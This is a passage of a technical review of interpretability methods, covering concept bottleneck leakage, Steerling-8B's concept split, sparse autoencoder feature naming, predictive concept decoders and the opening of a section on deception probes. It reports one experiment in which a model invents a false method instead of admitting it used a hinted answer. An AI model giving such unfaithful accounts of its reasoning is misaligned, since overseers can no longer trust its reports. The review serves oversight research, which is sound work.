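The similar top weights show that the hybrid model uses its named concepts much as the non-leaky model does. They don't show that those concepts decide its answers, because the hybrid could still rely heavily on its 500 unnamed activations. An input's contribution to a linear head's output depends on its value as well as its weight. Named scores lie between 0 and 1, but the unnamed activations have no such limit, so one with a small weight can still contribute a lot. Hundreds of small contributions can also add up.

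Debot and Marra measure this reliance more directly. Their Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which a model gives the same answer when the side channel no longer depends on the input:

SIS = P(y_x = ȳ_x),

where y_x is the normal answer for input x and ȳ_x is the answer without input-specific information from the side channel. An SIS of 60% means that the side channel changes the answer for 40% of inputs. With 1,000 test inputs, the standard bound that the paper uses puts the true value within about 4 percentage points of the estimate, with 95% confidence. (The paper gives 2 points, which is too narrow.)

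Models that Debot and Marra trained only for accuracy had low scores, even when the task was to add two handwritten digits and the concepts were the digits, which fully determine the sum. So models use side channels even when the named concepts would be enough, not only to supply missing information. With a linear head, the side channel can also help by carrying combinations of concepts that a weighted sum can't express.

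Training can reduce this reliance by penalising differences between the model's answers with and without the side channel. For a linear model that judged whether celebrities looked young, the penalty shifted the largest weights from unnamed activations to concepts such as "grey hair". Accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%. The penalty also made models more responsive to corrections, but Debot and Marra stress that a model can respond strongly to corrected concepts and still get much of its label information from the side channel.

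Some side channels have a narrower role. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a model for classifying clothing that has one side-channel value per class. Some of the values for classes that the concepts could identify, such as "bag", hardly varied between images. The values for "shirt" and "T-shirt", which the concepts could not separate, varied much more. This pattern fits a side channel that mainly fills gaps in the concept set, although variation alone doesn't prove that a value affects the answer. Such a side channel is easier to justify than 500 activations that can affect every class.

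### Are partial explanations enough?

In response to concerns about interpretability, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a partial explanation is still useful. Experts also explain their judgements partly in terms of a few nameable features. If the concept set is incomplete, he argues, even a non-leaky model can't fully explain its predictions, so people would give up a lot of accuracy for an explanation that is no better. He also considers many claims that leakage reduces interpretability unfalsifiable, because they lack a testable definition of interpretability.

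His demand for testable definitions is reasonable, but his comparison overlooks the difference between explaining the label and explaining the model's answer. In a non-leaky model with an incomplete concept set, the concepts can't fully explain why a bird is a curlew. But the concept scores completely determine the model's answer, so they explain why it answered "curlew" even if some of them are wrong or ungrounded. In a hybrid model, two photographs with identical scores on the named concepts can get different answers, and those scores can't explain the difference. SIS turns this into a testable claim about interpretability, and models with similar concept accuracy and intervention curves can differ greatly on it.

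Espinosa Zarlenga sets aside the safety objections, including the risk that leakage encourages shortcut learning and evidence that corrections can stop working properly when new inputs differ from the training data. He considers these concerns legitimate but notes that shortcuts affect neural networks in general. That is a fair reason not to blame concept models for the whole problem, but a side channel lets shortcuts affect the answer in a way that a person reading the concept scores can't see. If most training photographs of curlews show mudflats, for example, the unnamed activations could carry information about the mud that counts as evidence for "curlew" while every named score remained accurate.

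## When does a linear head make the concept layer redundant?

The linearity problem arises when one linear layer computes the concept scores and another takes them as input. The two layers are then equivalent to a single matrix, W = W_f W_c, but this doesn't always make the concept layer redundant.

### Two linear layers make one

Suppose an image network produces a vector h of d features. The matrix W_c has one row per concept, and W_f has one row per class. Whether the concept layer restricts the classifier depends on which matrices W the two can produce. Each row of W is a weighted sum of the rows of W_c, so a given W is possible only if all its rows are such sums. If W_c has d linearly independent rows, which requires at least as many concepts as features, its rows span the whole feature space and any W is possible. One head that produces it is

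W_f = W (W_cᵀ W_c)⁻¹ W_cᵀ,

because multiplying this by W_c gives back W. The condition concerns only the numbers in W_c, so the names of the concepts make no difference. Even rows of random numbers almost always meet it once there are enough of them.

In the smallest example there are two features, h₁ and h₂, and two concepts. "Curved beak" has the score h₁ + h₂ and "long legs" has the score h₁ − h₂. A head that gives each a weight of 0.5 computes

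0.5(h₁ + h₂) + 0.5(h₁ − h₂) = h₁.

The output is simply the first feature. Renaming the concepts "emperor" and "magistrate" would leave every prediction unchanged.

Interventions still work in this model, so raising the "curved beak" score by 1 raises the output by 0.5. But high accuracy is no evidence that the concepts are relevant, because the head can undo any mixing by W_c.

The weights can also be arbitrary. Suppose the model has a third concept with the score 2h₁. The head could compute h₁ by giving this concept a weight of 0.5 and ignoring the other two, or by giving all three a weight of 0.25. Both heads make the same predictions on every photograph, but a person reading their weights would get different explanations.

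When there are fewer concepts than features, a linear head on the concepts can't reproduce every weight matrix W, but it may still reproduce the useful ones. A classifier for 100 classes needs at most 99 independent directions, because adding the same vector to every row of W doesn't change the predicted probabilities. A few hundred concepts could be enough if their rows span those directions. The rank condition is therefore sufficient for redundancy but not necessary.

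### Random strings as concepts

Tapli and colleagues tested this on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, using the label-free design described earlier. They trained a linear layer to predict the image-text model's concept scores from the features of a standard image network, then trained a linear head to predict the classes.

The relevant concept set had 4,751 phrases that GPT-3 generated from the class names. The researchers replaced it with either 2,500 random strings of lower-case letters, such as "hboxpfschan", or words from the Wikipedia page on Roman law, such as "mancipatio". The linear models were over 85% accurate with either replacement, compared with 88.0% with the relevant concepts. A linear classifier trained directly on the image features reached 91.3%.

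Random strings work because the image-text model converts any text, even meaningless text, into a vector. Each concept score measures how closely the photograph's vector matches a text's vector. Thousands of these scores give the photograph's position along many directions, and the head can combine them into evidence for each class.

A concept layer can have fewer independent directions than concepts. All the target scores come from the same image vector, so if that vector has m entries, the scores can vary in at most m independent ways. A linear encoder that fits them by least squares has the same limit. This limit may be one reason the linear concept models fell a few points short of the direct classifier, and the penalties on the head's weights may be another.

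Since accuracy can't show whether a concept set is irrelevant, Tapli and colleagues propose a check to run before training. It converts the 100 highest concept scores for each photograph into probabilities and calculates their entropy. Relevant concepts should produce a few high scores and therefore a low entropy. On ImageNet100, with the image-text model SAIL, the entropy was 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. The maximum possible entropy is 4.61.

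The check is less reliable with other image-text models. With CLIP, relevant concepts and Roman-law terms were almost tied on ImageNet100 (4.479 and 4.480). On CUB, the Roman-law terms did slightly better than the bird attributes (4.42 against 4.46). The check also measures only how concentrated the scores are, so it can't show whether a trained model uses those scores.

### What a non-linear layer changes

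Tapli and colleagues address this by putting a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, between two linear layers in the concept encoder. They also use distillation, which trains the head to match both the correct labels and the direct linear classifier's outputs. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet100.

| Concept encoder | Relevant concepts | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.0% | over 85% |
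| Non-linear, with distillation | 85.5% | about 60% |

Without distillation, the non-linear model reached 82.3% accuracy with relevant concepts. Replacing them with random strings lowered accuracy by roughly 25 points, to about 60%, and made the results vary more across ten training runs. The choice of concepts now matters, which is an improvement, but 60% is still high for meaningless concepts, since guessing would give 1%.

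Tapli and colleagues argue that the ReLU stops the model from bypassing the concepts by merging its matrices. However, their non-linear model computes

W_f W₂ ReLU(W₁ h),

where W₁ and W₂ are the two layers of the encoder and W₂ produces the concept scores. The product W_f W₂ is still a single matrix. The concept scores are therefore as redundant as before, except that the head now effectively reads the hidden features ReLU(W₁ h) instead of h.

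W₁, however, can't merge with the head. It is trained to predict the concept scores, so a poor concept set can give the encoder poor hidden features. The model's dependence on the concept set thus comes from training, and its strength could vary with details such as the width of the hidden layer.

Placing the ReLU after the concept scores would prevent an exact merger in most cases, but not all. Suppose one concept, "curved beak", has the score z and another, "straight beak", has the score −z. A head with weights of 1 and −1 computes

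ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z,

which recovers the original linear score. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 discards much more information. Even so, the experiment with random planes described earlier showed that enough meaningless binary concepts can still predict the class fairly well.

Non-linearity alone therefore can't guarantee that a model uses its concepts as named. Distillation complicates this further because its teacher is a classifier with no concepts. In this design, distillation trains only the head, so it can't change the concept scores, but it can teach the head to use any class information left in them. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that their distilled models still need testing for leakage.

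### Limiting the concepts per class

An earlier remedy, used in VLG-CBM (2024), was to limit how many concepts the head could use for each class. If a class may use only five concepts, its row of W must be a weighted sum of at most five rows of W_c, so the head can no longer combine thousands of arbitrary scores.

In the two-feature example, the head cannot recover h₁ if it can use only one concept per class. Suppose one photograph has features (2, −3) and another has (1, 1). The first should get the higher output because its h₁ is larger. But a head that uses only h₁ + h₂ scores them −1 and 2, which reverses the order. The other concept, h₁ − h₂, fails on other pairs of photographs.

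A strict limit on the number of concepts does more than a penalty on the weights. Tapli and colleagues' training included a penalty meant to encourage sparse use of concepts, but their linear models still did well with random strings. A short list of concepts is also easier to read.

A sparse head prevents the model from combining many irrelevant scores into an answer, but it can't exclude a concept score that already detects the class. If h₁, the score for "curved beak", detects curlews, the head needs only one non-zero weight to predict "curlew". This is how VLG-CBM could stay accurate with random words in the experiment described earlier.

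### An exact split in a language model

The same algebra applies to a large language model. The announcement Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) introduced a model with eight billion parameters that the company designed to trace its output to concepts. Instead of writing one token at a time from left to right, the model fills in blocks of 64 masked tokens. Before the final layer, it divides its internal state h, a vector of 4,096 numbers, into three parts:

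h̄ = k̂ + û + ε.

- The known part, k̂, is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 concepts that Guide Labs named before training. Each weight is an activation between 0 and 1.
- The unknown part, û, is a similar sum for 101,196 concepts that the model learns without labels.
- The residual, ε = h − k̂ − û, is whatever the other two parts leave out.

The final layer is linear. It has a weight vector W_y for each token y, so that token's logit, its score before conversion into a probability, splits exactly:

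ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y.

A known concept i with activation k_i and vector K_i contributes k_i(K_i·W_y) to the logit for output y. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) gave the same formula for an earlier design without a residual.

The term K_i·W_y does not depend on the text. Each concept therefore adds a fixed pattern to the token logits, and the text determines only the activation that scales it. In an invented example, the pattern for "wading birds" is +2 for "heron", +1.5 for "marsh" and −0.5 for "engine". At an activation of 0.8, the concept adds 1.6, 1.2 and −0.4 to those logits, whatever the passage is about.

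Because the head is linear, a concept's contribution to the output can be calculated exactly. Halving the concept's activation halves its contribution if everything else stays fixed. A forum post titled *Steerling-8B* objected that training on concept labels could make a model look interpretable even though its concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The linear path largely answers that objection for a single prediction, because changing an activation has a known effect on every logit.

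As long as nobody edits the concepts or removes the residual, the finished model's output is exactly what the final layer would produce without the concept module. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* mentions this in an appendix. It follows because substituting the definition of the residual into the sum gives h̄ = h.

Suppose the known part adds 4 to a token's logit, the unknown part adds 5 and the residual adds 1, for a total of 10. Deleting the known part while keeping the residual fixed lowers the logit to 6. If the software instead recalculates the residual, the residual rises to 5 and the logit stays at 10. An edit at this layer therefore works only if the residual keeps its old value.

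The concept module does affect training. The developers randomly dropped the residual, which encouraged the model to put information into the concept parts. They also sometimes replaced the known part with one built from the concept annotations, to discourage leakage.

In one of their smaller experiments, they compared 1.5-billion-parameter models that kept making this replacement half the time with models that phased it out early. Phasing it out lowered the match between concept vectors and names from about 3.7 to 2.6 on a five-point scale, but had almost no effect on validation loss or benchmark scores. The model's performance may therefore depend little on the concept names, and, as with the random strings, good performance was not evidence that the names fit. In the full-size model, the developers phased out the replacement only after the main training run, and the match did not decline.

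### What the alignment score measures

That five-point scale is called known concept alignment. To calculate it, the developers pass a concept's vector through the final layer and list the tokens it boosts most. They give this list, the concept's name and a one-sentence description to another language model, Mistral Small 3.1, which rates how well the tokens represent the concept, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (clearly). The final score is the average over a random sample of concepts.

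Under the instructions, indirect matches count as relevant, such as "Wiley", "ISBN" and "paperback" for "academic publishers". The full-size model's alignment was 3.73 after its main training run and 3.81 after instruction tuning. A rating of 4 means most tokens fit and a few don't, so the typical concept falls slightly short of that.

During the main run, no training loss directly connects a concept's vector to the tokens that express it, so this level of alignment is meaningful evidence. But the judge is given no passages or activations, so the score measures whether a concept boosts suitable tokens but not whether it does so in the right passages. If someone swapped the activations of "wading birds" and "contract law" and left their vectors alone, both concepts would become active in the wrong passages and their alignment would not change.

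Steering experiments have a similar limit. The developers added a concept's vector to the model's internal state while it wrote, and a language model rated from 0 to 2 how strongly the text expressed the concept. The average was 0.03 without steering, 0.91 when the prompt named and described the concept, and 1.07 with steering. Further training that included practice with steering raised the steered average to 1.25. These results show that the vectors can push the text towards the named concepts, but they don't test what makes a concept active when nobody is steering.

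### Does the activation follow the text?

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* distinguishes causal faithfulness, which concerns a concept's effect on the output, from semantic faithfulness, which concerns whether the concept's description is accurate. In its example, a "sports" concept also contains hidden information about gender. The concept's calculated contribution to the output would still be correct, but its name would be incomplete.

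The best evidence on activations is Guide Labs' report that the model detected known concepts in held-out text with an AUROC of 0.962. Such strong agreement with the labels makes it unlikely that activations are generally unrelated to their concepts.

However, an automated annotator produced the labels for chunks of text, usually a few sentences long. They record that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, but not where, and a missing label doesn't prove that the concept is absent. The developers' study of human readers tested whether concept names suited lists of characteristic words, without showing the readers any activations, so it doesn't make up for these limitations.

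The training loss also leaves open where a concept becomes active. For each chunk, it combines the activations k_t at the masked tokens into

P = 1 − Π_t (1 − k_t),

the probability that the concept occurs at least once. Suppose a chunk has 100 masked tokens. One activation of 0.99 with zeros elsewhere gives P = 0.99, but so does an activation of about 0.045 at every token. The loss treats these two cases as equally good, although a person looking at individual tokens would read them very differently.

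The developers also report a concept loss of 0.002, but even a model that didn't use the text could have a low loss. If ten of the 33,732 concepts applied to each chunk, such a model could give every concept a probability of 10/33,732 and have a loss of only 0.0027. The AUROC is more informative because the many absent concepts don't dominate it.

The chunk labels describe the full text, including the masked tokens that the model has to predict. Training therefore rewards an activation that anticipates a concept in the hidden words. At a masked token, the activation could reflect the visible text, the output the model is about to produce, or both.

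Testing whether a concept's activation only detects the model's output would require passages where the model predicts the same token but the concept is present in some and absent in others. The overall AUROC, the exact split and the alignment score can't replace this comparison.

### How much of the prediction goes through concepts?

To measure how much the model relies on its concepts, the developers calculate

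(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

and average it over predictions on held-out text. Guide Labs gave the result as over 84% at the model's release. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports it for three stages of training. The residual's share in the table is the remainder.

| Training stage | Known and unknown concepts | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 85.1% | 14.9% |
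| Mid-training | 87.6% | 12.4% |
| Instruction tuning | 89.3% | 10.7% |

The first column combines concepts that had names before training with concepts that did not, so its 89.3% does not measure how much of the prediction a person can attribute to the 33,732 named concepts. The total would be the same if the named concepts contributed 80% and the others 9.3%, or the other way round.

Taking absolute values can also hide cancellation between contributions. Suppose the known part adds 10 to a logit, the unknown part subtracts 10 and the residual adds 2. The concept share is 20/22, or 91%, although the final logit of 2 equals the residual's contribution. A concept that added 5 to every token's logit would also raise the concept share without changing any token's probability. The share measures the size of the terms, which may differ from their effect on the model's choice of token.

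Removing the residual is a more direct test. In the smaller models described earlier, training without it clearly lowered performance. But Guide Labs found that removing it from the finished eight-billion-parameter model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This suggests that the known and unknown concept parts together contain most of the information those tasks need, but it doesn't show how much of that information is in the known part. Removing the unknown part as well would test what the model can do with its named concepts alone.

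People can also name the unknown concepts afterwards. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) names them based on the tokens each concept boosts. It reports concepts for British spelling, for spelled-out numbers and for "you" in six languages. Names chosen this way describe a concept's effect on the output. A concept that boosts "colour" and "centre" may become active because the passage is in British English, or only when the model is about to write a word with a British spelling. Its list of boosted tokens would be the same in both cases.

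## Do sparse autoencoder features describe the input or the coming output?

Guide Labs designed Steerling-8B around its concepts. More often, researchers train a sparse autoencoder on a model that already exists and name the features afterwards. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training loss as

L = E[‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁],

where x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activations x, and ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the feature activations. The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises heavy use of features, and λ sets how much that counts. Some newer designs instead keep only the k largest activations for each input.

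The reconstruction and sparsity terms in a sparse autoencoder's loss don't contain a label, so they don't push features towards an answer as joint training does in a concept bottleneck model. But a language model's activations already contain information about the token it will write next, and a good reconstruction has to keep whatever accounts for much of their variation. An autoencoder can therefore learn features that track the coming output without being trained to predict it. The loss directly pushes features towards an answer only when developers add a label or a prediction task to it.

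### Input scores and output scores

Arad and colleagues use two scores to distinguish input features from output features. Both scores start from the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder vector boosts most when it is passed straight to the model's final layer, as in Guide Labs' alignment score. Researchers call this shortcut the logit lens.

The input score measures how well the list matches the text that activates the feature:

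- Collect between 20 and 100 sentences in which the feature is strongly active.
- In each sentence, find the token where it is most active.
- Calculate the share of these tokens that appear on the feature's list.

The output score measures how far the feature can make the model write the listed tokens:

- Run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and record its predictions for the next token.
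- Run it again after raising the feature by ten times the highest feature activation on the prompt.
- In each run, take the listed token that the model ranks highest and calculate (1 − r/|V|)p, where r is the token's rank, p is its probability and |V| is the size of the vocabulary.
- Subtract the first result from the second.

Any token with a substantial probability ranks near the top, so the output score is almost the same as the rise in probability.

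One feature in layer 8 responds to the word "primary", and its list contains variants of that word. Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is close to zero. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, but strong steering made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has variants of "hair" on its list, an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

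An input score of zero means only that the tokens that activate a feature are not the ones it promotes. The feature can still respond to the input. The "hair" feature, for example, might be active on a phrase such as "her long blond", just before the model writes "hair". Its name would then correctly describe the coming word but not the text so far.

Output features are useful for steering and may show what a model is about to write, but it is a mistake to treat their names as evidence about the input. Suppose a model is judging a fictional court case and a feature named "guilty" becomes active. If this is an output feature, it may reflect only the verdict the model is about to give. A reader who took it as a sign of incriminating evidence would be using the model's verdict to support that same verdict.

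### How the two kinds vary with depth

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of Google's two- and nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in the layers between scored low on both, so neither score explains what they do.

A few features scored high on both, but these often promoted words that go with the input word instead of the word itself. One feature that responded to "contact" made the model write "lenses".

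Choosing features by output score improved steering. The table gives results on AxBench, a steering benchmark in which a language model judges whether the text expresses the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions.

| Steering method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features, published result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
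| Autoencoder features with output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the gain from selecting features as two- to threefold. The gain is about threefold over the published results, but their own rerun without selection also beat those results. Selection improved the score over that rerun by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31. In a separate test, selection roughly doubled how often the steered text contained tokens from a feature's list. That test is partly circular, because the output score uses the same list.

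*Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026) studied a different kind of concept and found much less orientation towards the output. It grouped the activations of 100,000 tokens into clusters, separately for each layer. A language model then judged whether the tokens in a cluster, the tokens that followed them, or both best explained it. The language model classed 93.4% of clusters in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 96.3% in Qwen3-8B as input-oriented, and none as purely output-oriented. The rest had both kinds of evidence and became more common in the later layers.

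The two studies measure different things, so these results don't necessarily contradict the near-zero input scores in Gemma's later layers. Specht and colleagues would probably classify a cluster of words such as "blond" and "curly", which often come before "hair", as input-oriented or mixed. A feature that responded to the same words and promoted "hair" would have an input score of zero. The clusters also leave out many tokens. Across models, the median share of tokens in any cluster was 45%, and it fell from about 65% in early layers to 40% in later ones. Both studies support a shift towards the output in later layers, but the size of the shift depends heavily on the method.

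### Features without a fixed effect

The logit lens estimates a feature's effect on the output directly from its decoder vector. This works in Steerling-8B, where each concept boosts a fixed pattern of tokens, but in an ordinary model later layers can change a feature's effect from one text to the next.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how much this happens. They removed one active feature from the autoencoder's reconstruction and recorded the change in every token's logit:

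Δ = logits(reconstruction without the feature) − logits(full reconstruction).

Comparing two reconstructions keeps the autoencoder's own errors from counting as effects of the feature. The researchers made this comparison on up to 64 texts per feature and checked whether the changes followed a pattern. They used three types of autoencoder, all trained on layer 12 of 26 in the smaller Gemma 2 model.

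They compared two groups of features. Value-like features relate to stable facts, such as which country a city is in. Pointer-like features support an operation whose content comes from the prompt, such as finding an earlier sequence of words and copying the word that followed it. The table shows how many features had effects in a single direction or a few directions. Nearly all the others had no clear pattern.

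| Features | Analysed | A few directions | One direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like, all three autoencoders | 239 | 3 | 3 |
| Value-like, ReLU | 7,715 | 1,078 | 5 |
| Value-like, TopK | 1,167 | 424 | 14 |
| Value-like, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 530 | 6 |

(The pointer-like total counts a feature once for each task that selected it.)

The model clearly relied on the pointer-like features. In one task, it had to find trigger words and give the label that the prompt had assigned to them. Removing nine of these features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. Yet the pointer-like features don't fit either side of the input–output distinction. To be selected, a feature had to be active in at least 90% of examples, although the correct answers varied, so knowing that one is active does little to help predict the answer.

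The selection rule also makes their scattered effects less surprising, because a feature that helps to copy many different words must boost different tokens each time. The value-like result is more informative. Only 25 of the 10,632 value-like features had effects in a single direction, although one might expect a feature for "France" to have a steady effect. At this depth, a list of the tokens a feature boosts is a weak basis for naming it. The result may not hold for other models or for later layers, where less computation remains between the feature and the output.

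### Random baselines and what they imply for names

Most published feature names are a language model's descriptions of the input texts that activate each feature most strongly. A second model uses the description to predict which other texts activate the feature, and the accuracy of these predictions is the feature's interpretability score.

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether high scores require an autoencoder to learn meaningful features. They trained three restricted versions on activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3:

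- The frozen decoder keeps each feature's output vector at its random starting value.
- The soft-frozen decoder lets each vector move, but its cosine similarity to its random start must stay at 0.8 or above.
- The frozen encoder keeps the random weights that determine what each feature responds to. Only the activation threshold and the decoder can learn.

The soft-frozen version performed nearly as well as the fully trained autoencoder. In the main examples, it explained 79% of the variance in the activations, against 85% for the fully trained one, and its average interpretability score was 0.88, against 0.90. It also did as well or better at editing facts, such as changing a city's country without changing its language.

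However, a cosine of 0.8 leaves considerable room to learn, because up to 36% of a vector's squared length can come from directions perpendicular to its random starting direction. The fully frozen versions, which are a stricter test, explained only about 60% of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.63 on editing, against 0.72 to 0.74 with full training. They came closer to full training when a classifier could use just one feature to detect a known concept. A frozen decoder matched full training at 0.70, and a frozen encoder reached 0.65. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

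These results don't show that feature names are usually wrong. In the two versions with a restricted decoder, the encoder could still learn when to activate each feature, so a name could accurately describe the texts that activate it. The frozen encoder gives more reason to doubt what names reveal about the model. About 30% of its features scored above 0.7, where chance is 0.5, even though random weights determined what they responded to. An accurate name is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the named concept as a unit. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

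Their test on artificial data supports the same caution. They built activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. The recovered features were mostly the common ones. An overseer looking for a rare concept could get a good overall reconstruction and still have no feature for that concept.

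A wrong name for an output detector can also get a good interpretability score, because the texts that don't activate the feature are random and therefore easy to separate from those that do. Suppose a feature activates whenever a model is about to write "curlew". Many of the activating passages will mention a long, curved beak, and few random passages will. The name "curved beak" could then score well even though the feature tracks the coming word. A harder test would include passages about curved beaks that lead to other words, and passages that lead to "curlew" without mentioning a beak.

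### Adding a classifier to the loss

Some developers deliberately add the model's output to autoencoder training. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, introduced ClassifSAE for language models that sort texts into categories. Its loss is

L = λ₁L_SAE + λ₂CE(g(a_class), ŷ) + λ₃L_sparse.

The first term is the usual reconstruction loss. In the second term, CE is the cross-entropy loss of a small classifier g, which predicts ŷ from a subset of the features, a_class. The target ŷ is the category the language model chose, whether or not it was correct. The classifier's errors therefore push these features towards the model's output, much as errors in predicting the label push concept scores in joint training.

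The third term stops a few features from being active in almost every text. A feature can be active in up to 10% of the texts in each training batch without a penalty. If it is active in more, the term adds its weaker activations to the loss.

Le Bail and colleagues compared ClassifSAE with an ordinary autoencoder on seven language models and four tasks, using 20 features each time. In six of the seven models, removing an active feature changed the model's answer more often with ClassifSAE. In BERT, for example, the rate was 10%, compared with 2% for the ordinary autoencoder. In every model, texts that activated the same feature were also more similar to one another with ClassifSAE.

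The first improvement is expected from training on the model's answers. The second is ambiguous, because the similarity score compares a feature's texts with pairs from the whole dataset. Texts in the same category tend to resemble each other, so a feature that detected only the category could also score well. Comparing texts within the same predicted category would be more informative.

The researchers say that the features do not collapse into one per category, and give examples such as separate features for technology companies and cybersecurity. If those names are right, the features give more detail than the answer "technology". But the evidence consists of selected examples, and the 10% activity limit would discourage a complete collapse anyway. In a news dataset with four equally common categories, a feature active for a whole category would be active in 25% of texts, so staying within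 the limit would take at least three features per category, whatever they represented.

### Predictive Concept Decoders

A more radical change is to remove the reconstruction term. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder to turn activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into a short list of concepts, and a decoder to predict later text from that list.

For each training example, they divided a passage into three parts of 16 tokens. The subject model processed the first two parts. The encoder then reduced its activations at each token in the middle part to 16 active concepts from a dictionary of 32,768. The decoder, an adapted copy of the same language model, had to predict the third part. With s_t as its tokens and E(x) as the encoded concepts, the main loss was

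−Σ_t log p(s_t | s_1, …, s_{t−1}, E(x)).

This loss rewards the encoder only for keeping information that helps predict the coming text. But predicting 16 tokens of ordinary writing takes more information than predicting the next word, so the encoder can still keep concepts about the topic or the author. In a second stage, Huang and colleagues froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about the subject model, such as what it had assumed about a user.

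Changing the objective made the concepts easier to describe than those of ordinary autoencoders when training data was limited, but with more data, ordinary autoencoders that could use 50 features at a time did better. Autoencoders trained to preserve the model's predictions also stopped improving early, which suggests that the prediction objective caused this.

Some concept descriptions also poorly reflected what the concept did. In one conversation, the system message implied that the user was male, but the encoder received activations only from the user's question about hormones. The paper lists two concepts as relevant to this conversation, with descriptions that refer to the names "Jeff" and "Luis". These concepts may have indicated to the decoder that the user was male, but a person reading the descriptions would think they were about someone with one of those names.

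Several experiments bear on whether the concepts reveal more than the model's behaviour:

- The researchers asked the subject model for a large prime number and gave it the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked how it had found the answer, it usually invented a method. The decoder revealed the hint more often. However, the hint was in the text that the encoder processed, and the model used it every time. The test therefore can't distinguish a concept for using a hint from one for seeing it.
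- In another test, they added the direction for one of 58 concepts, such as "oceans", to the model's activations while it processed the message "Hi." Both the new dictionary and an ordinary autoencoder usually had at least one related concept among the 16 best matches. The ordinary autoencoder had more relevant ones.
- The model refused 50 harmful requests and usually cited the user's safety. The decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time, and a concept with "legal or formal contexts" in its description was among the most active in 48 cases. The same description also mentions full stops and future events. It would help to know how often this concept is active when the model answers a harmless request.
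- When the model wrongly judged 9.11 to be greater than 9.9, concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier work had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrected this error.

The last result is the best evidence that the concepts can provide information beyond the output, because "dates" explains the mistake and independent interventions support that explanation. In another test, the decoder sometimes detected that the model was about to comply with a harmful request, but this is still a prediction of behaviour. None of these experiments measured what a concept adds once the output is known.

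### Finding concepts that nobody specified

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, defend sparse autoencoders by separating two uses: acting on a known concept, for example by detecting it or steering towards it, and discovering which concepts matter when nobody can list them in advance. They argue that most of the disappointing results concern the first use.

Peng and colleagues describe an evaluation on 113 text-classification tasks in which classifiers that used autoencoder features did no better than those that used the original activations. They point out that a reconstruction loses information, so this result is not surprising. As examples of discovery, they cite work that used autoencoders to find concepts that predict how many people click on a headline, and work on what a language model represents while it adds numbers or writes a poem. A concept bottleneck model can't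 discover concepts by itself because its developers have to choose them first.

Experiments by Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) in *From Isolation to Entanglement* support the first half of this argument. They generated sentences with known tense, voice, sentiment and subject area, and controlled how often these properties occurred together. Probes trained on labels identified the properties much better than sparse autoencoders did. Most methods, including the probes, got worse once the correlation between two properties in the training data exceeded 0.5. Most autoencoder features corresponded to only one property, but steering with a feature usually changed several. Knowing that a feature correlates with only one concept is therefore not enough to predict how it will affect the output.

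The distinction is useful because researchers using features for discovery can tolerate some wrong names. If a feature suggests that headlines about protests get more clicks, a researcher can treat its name as a hypothesis, label new headlines, and test the idea without the autoencoder. A wrong name then wastes time but need not mislead anyone. An overseer who relies on the feature during a live decision has no such check unless someone has already tested the name.

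When the aim is to explain a model's answer, ranking features by how well they predict that answer will favour output detectors, which predict it best. Statistical corrections don't remove this bias. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) paired each of 512 features in a small language model with an artificial copy that had similar correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the label. Only 129 features beat their copies by enough to pass the test when predicting the sentiment of film reviews. This method guards against chance correlations, but a feature that merely tracked a model's answer would pass easily because its correlation with the answer is real.

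## Do truth and deception probes read the concept or the expected answer?

Researchers name a sparse autoencoder's features after training it, but they choose a probe's concept first and train the probe on labelled examples. Choosing the concept first doesn't guarantee that the probe learns it, because labels can teach a probe to separate the concept from something else only if the two differ in some training examples. In the ally conversations of Jayabahu's secret-bit game, the true bit and the prescribed answer always match, which is the perfect aliasing described earlier.

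### Why the two AUROCs sum to one

When the training data contain only ally conversations, a probe for the true bit and a probe for the prescribed answer are the same probe. Let S₁ be its score for a random rival conversation in which the bit is 1, and S₀ its score for one in which the bit is 0. As a detector of the truth, its AUROC is

A_truth = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½P(S₁ = S₀).

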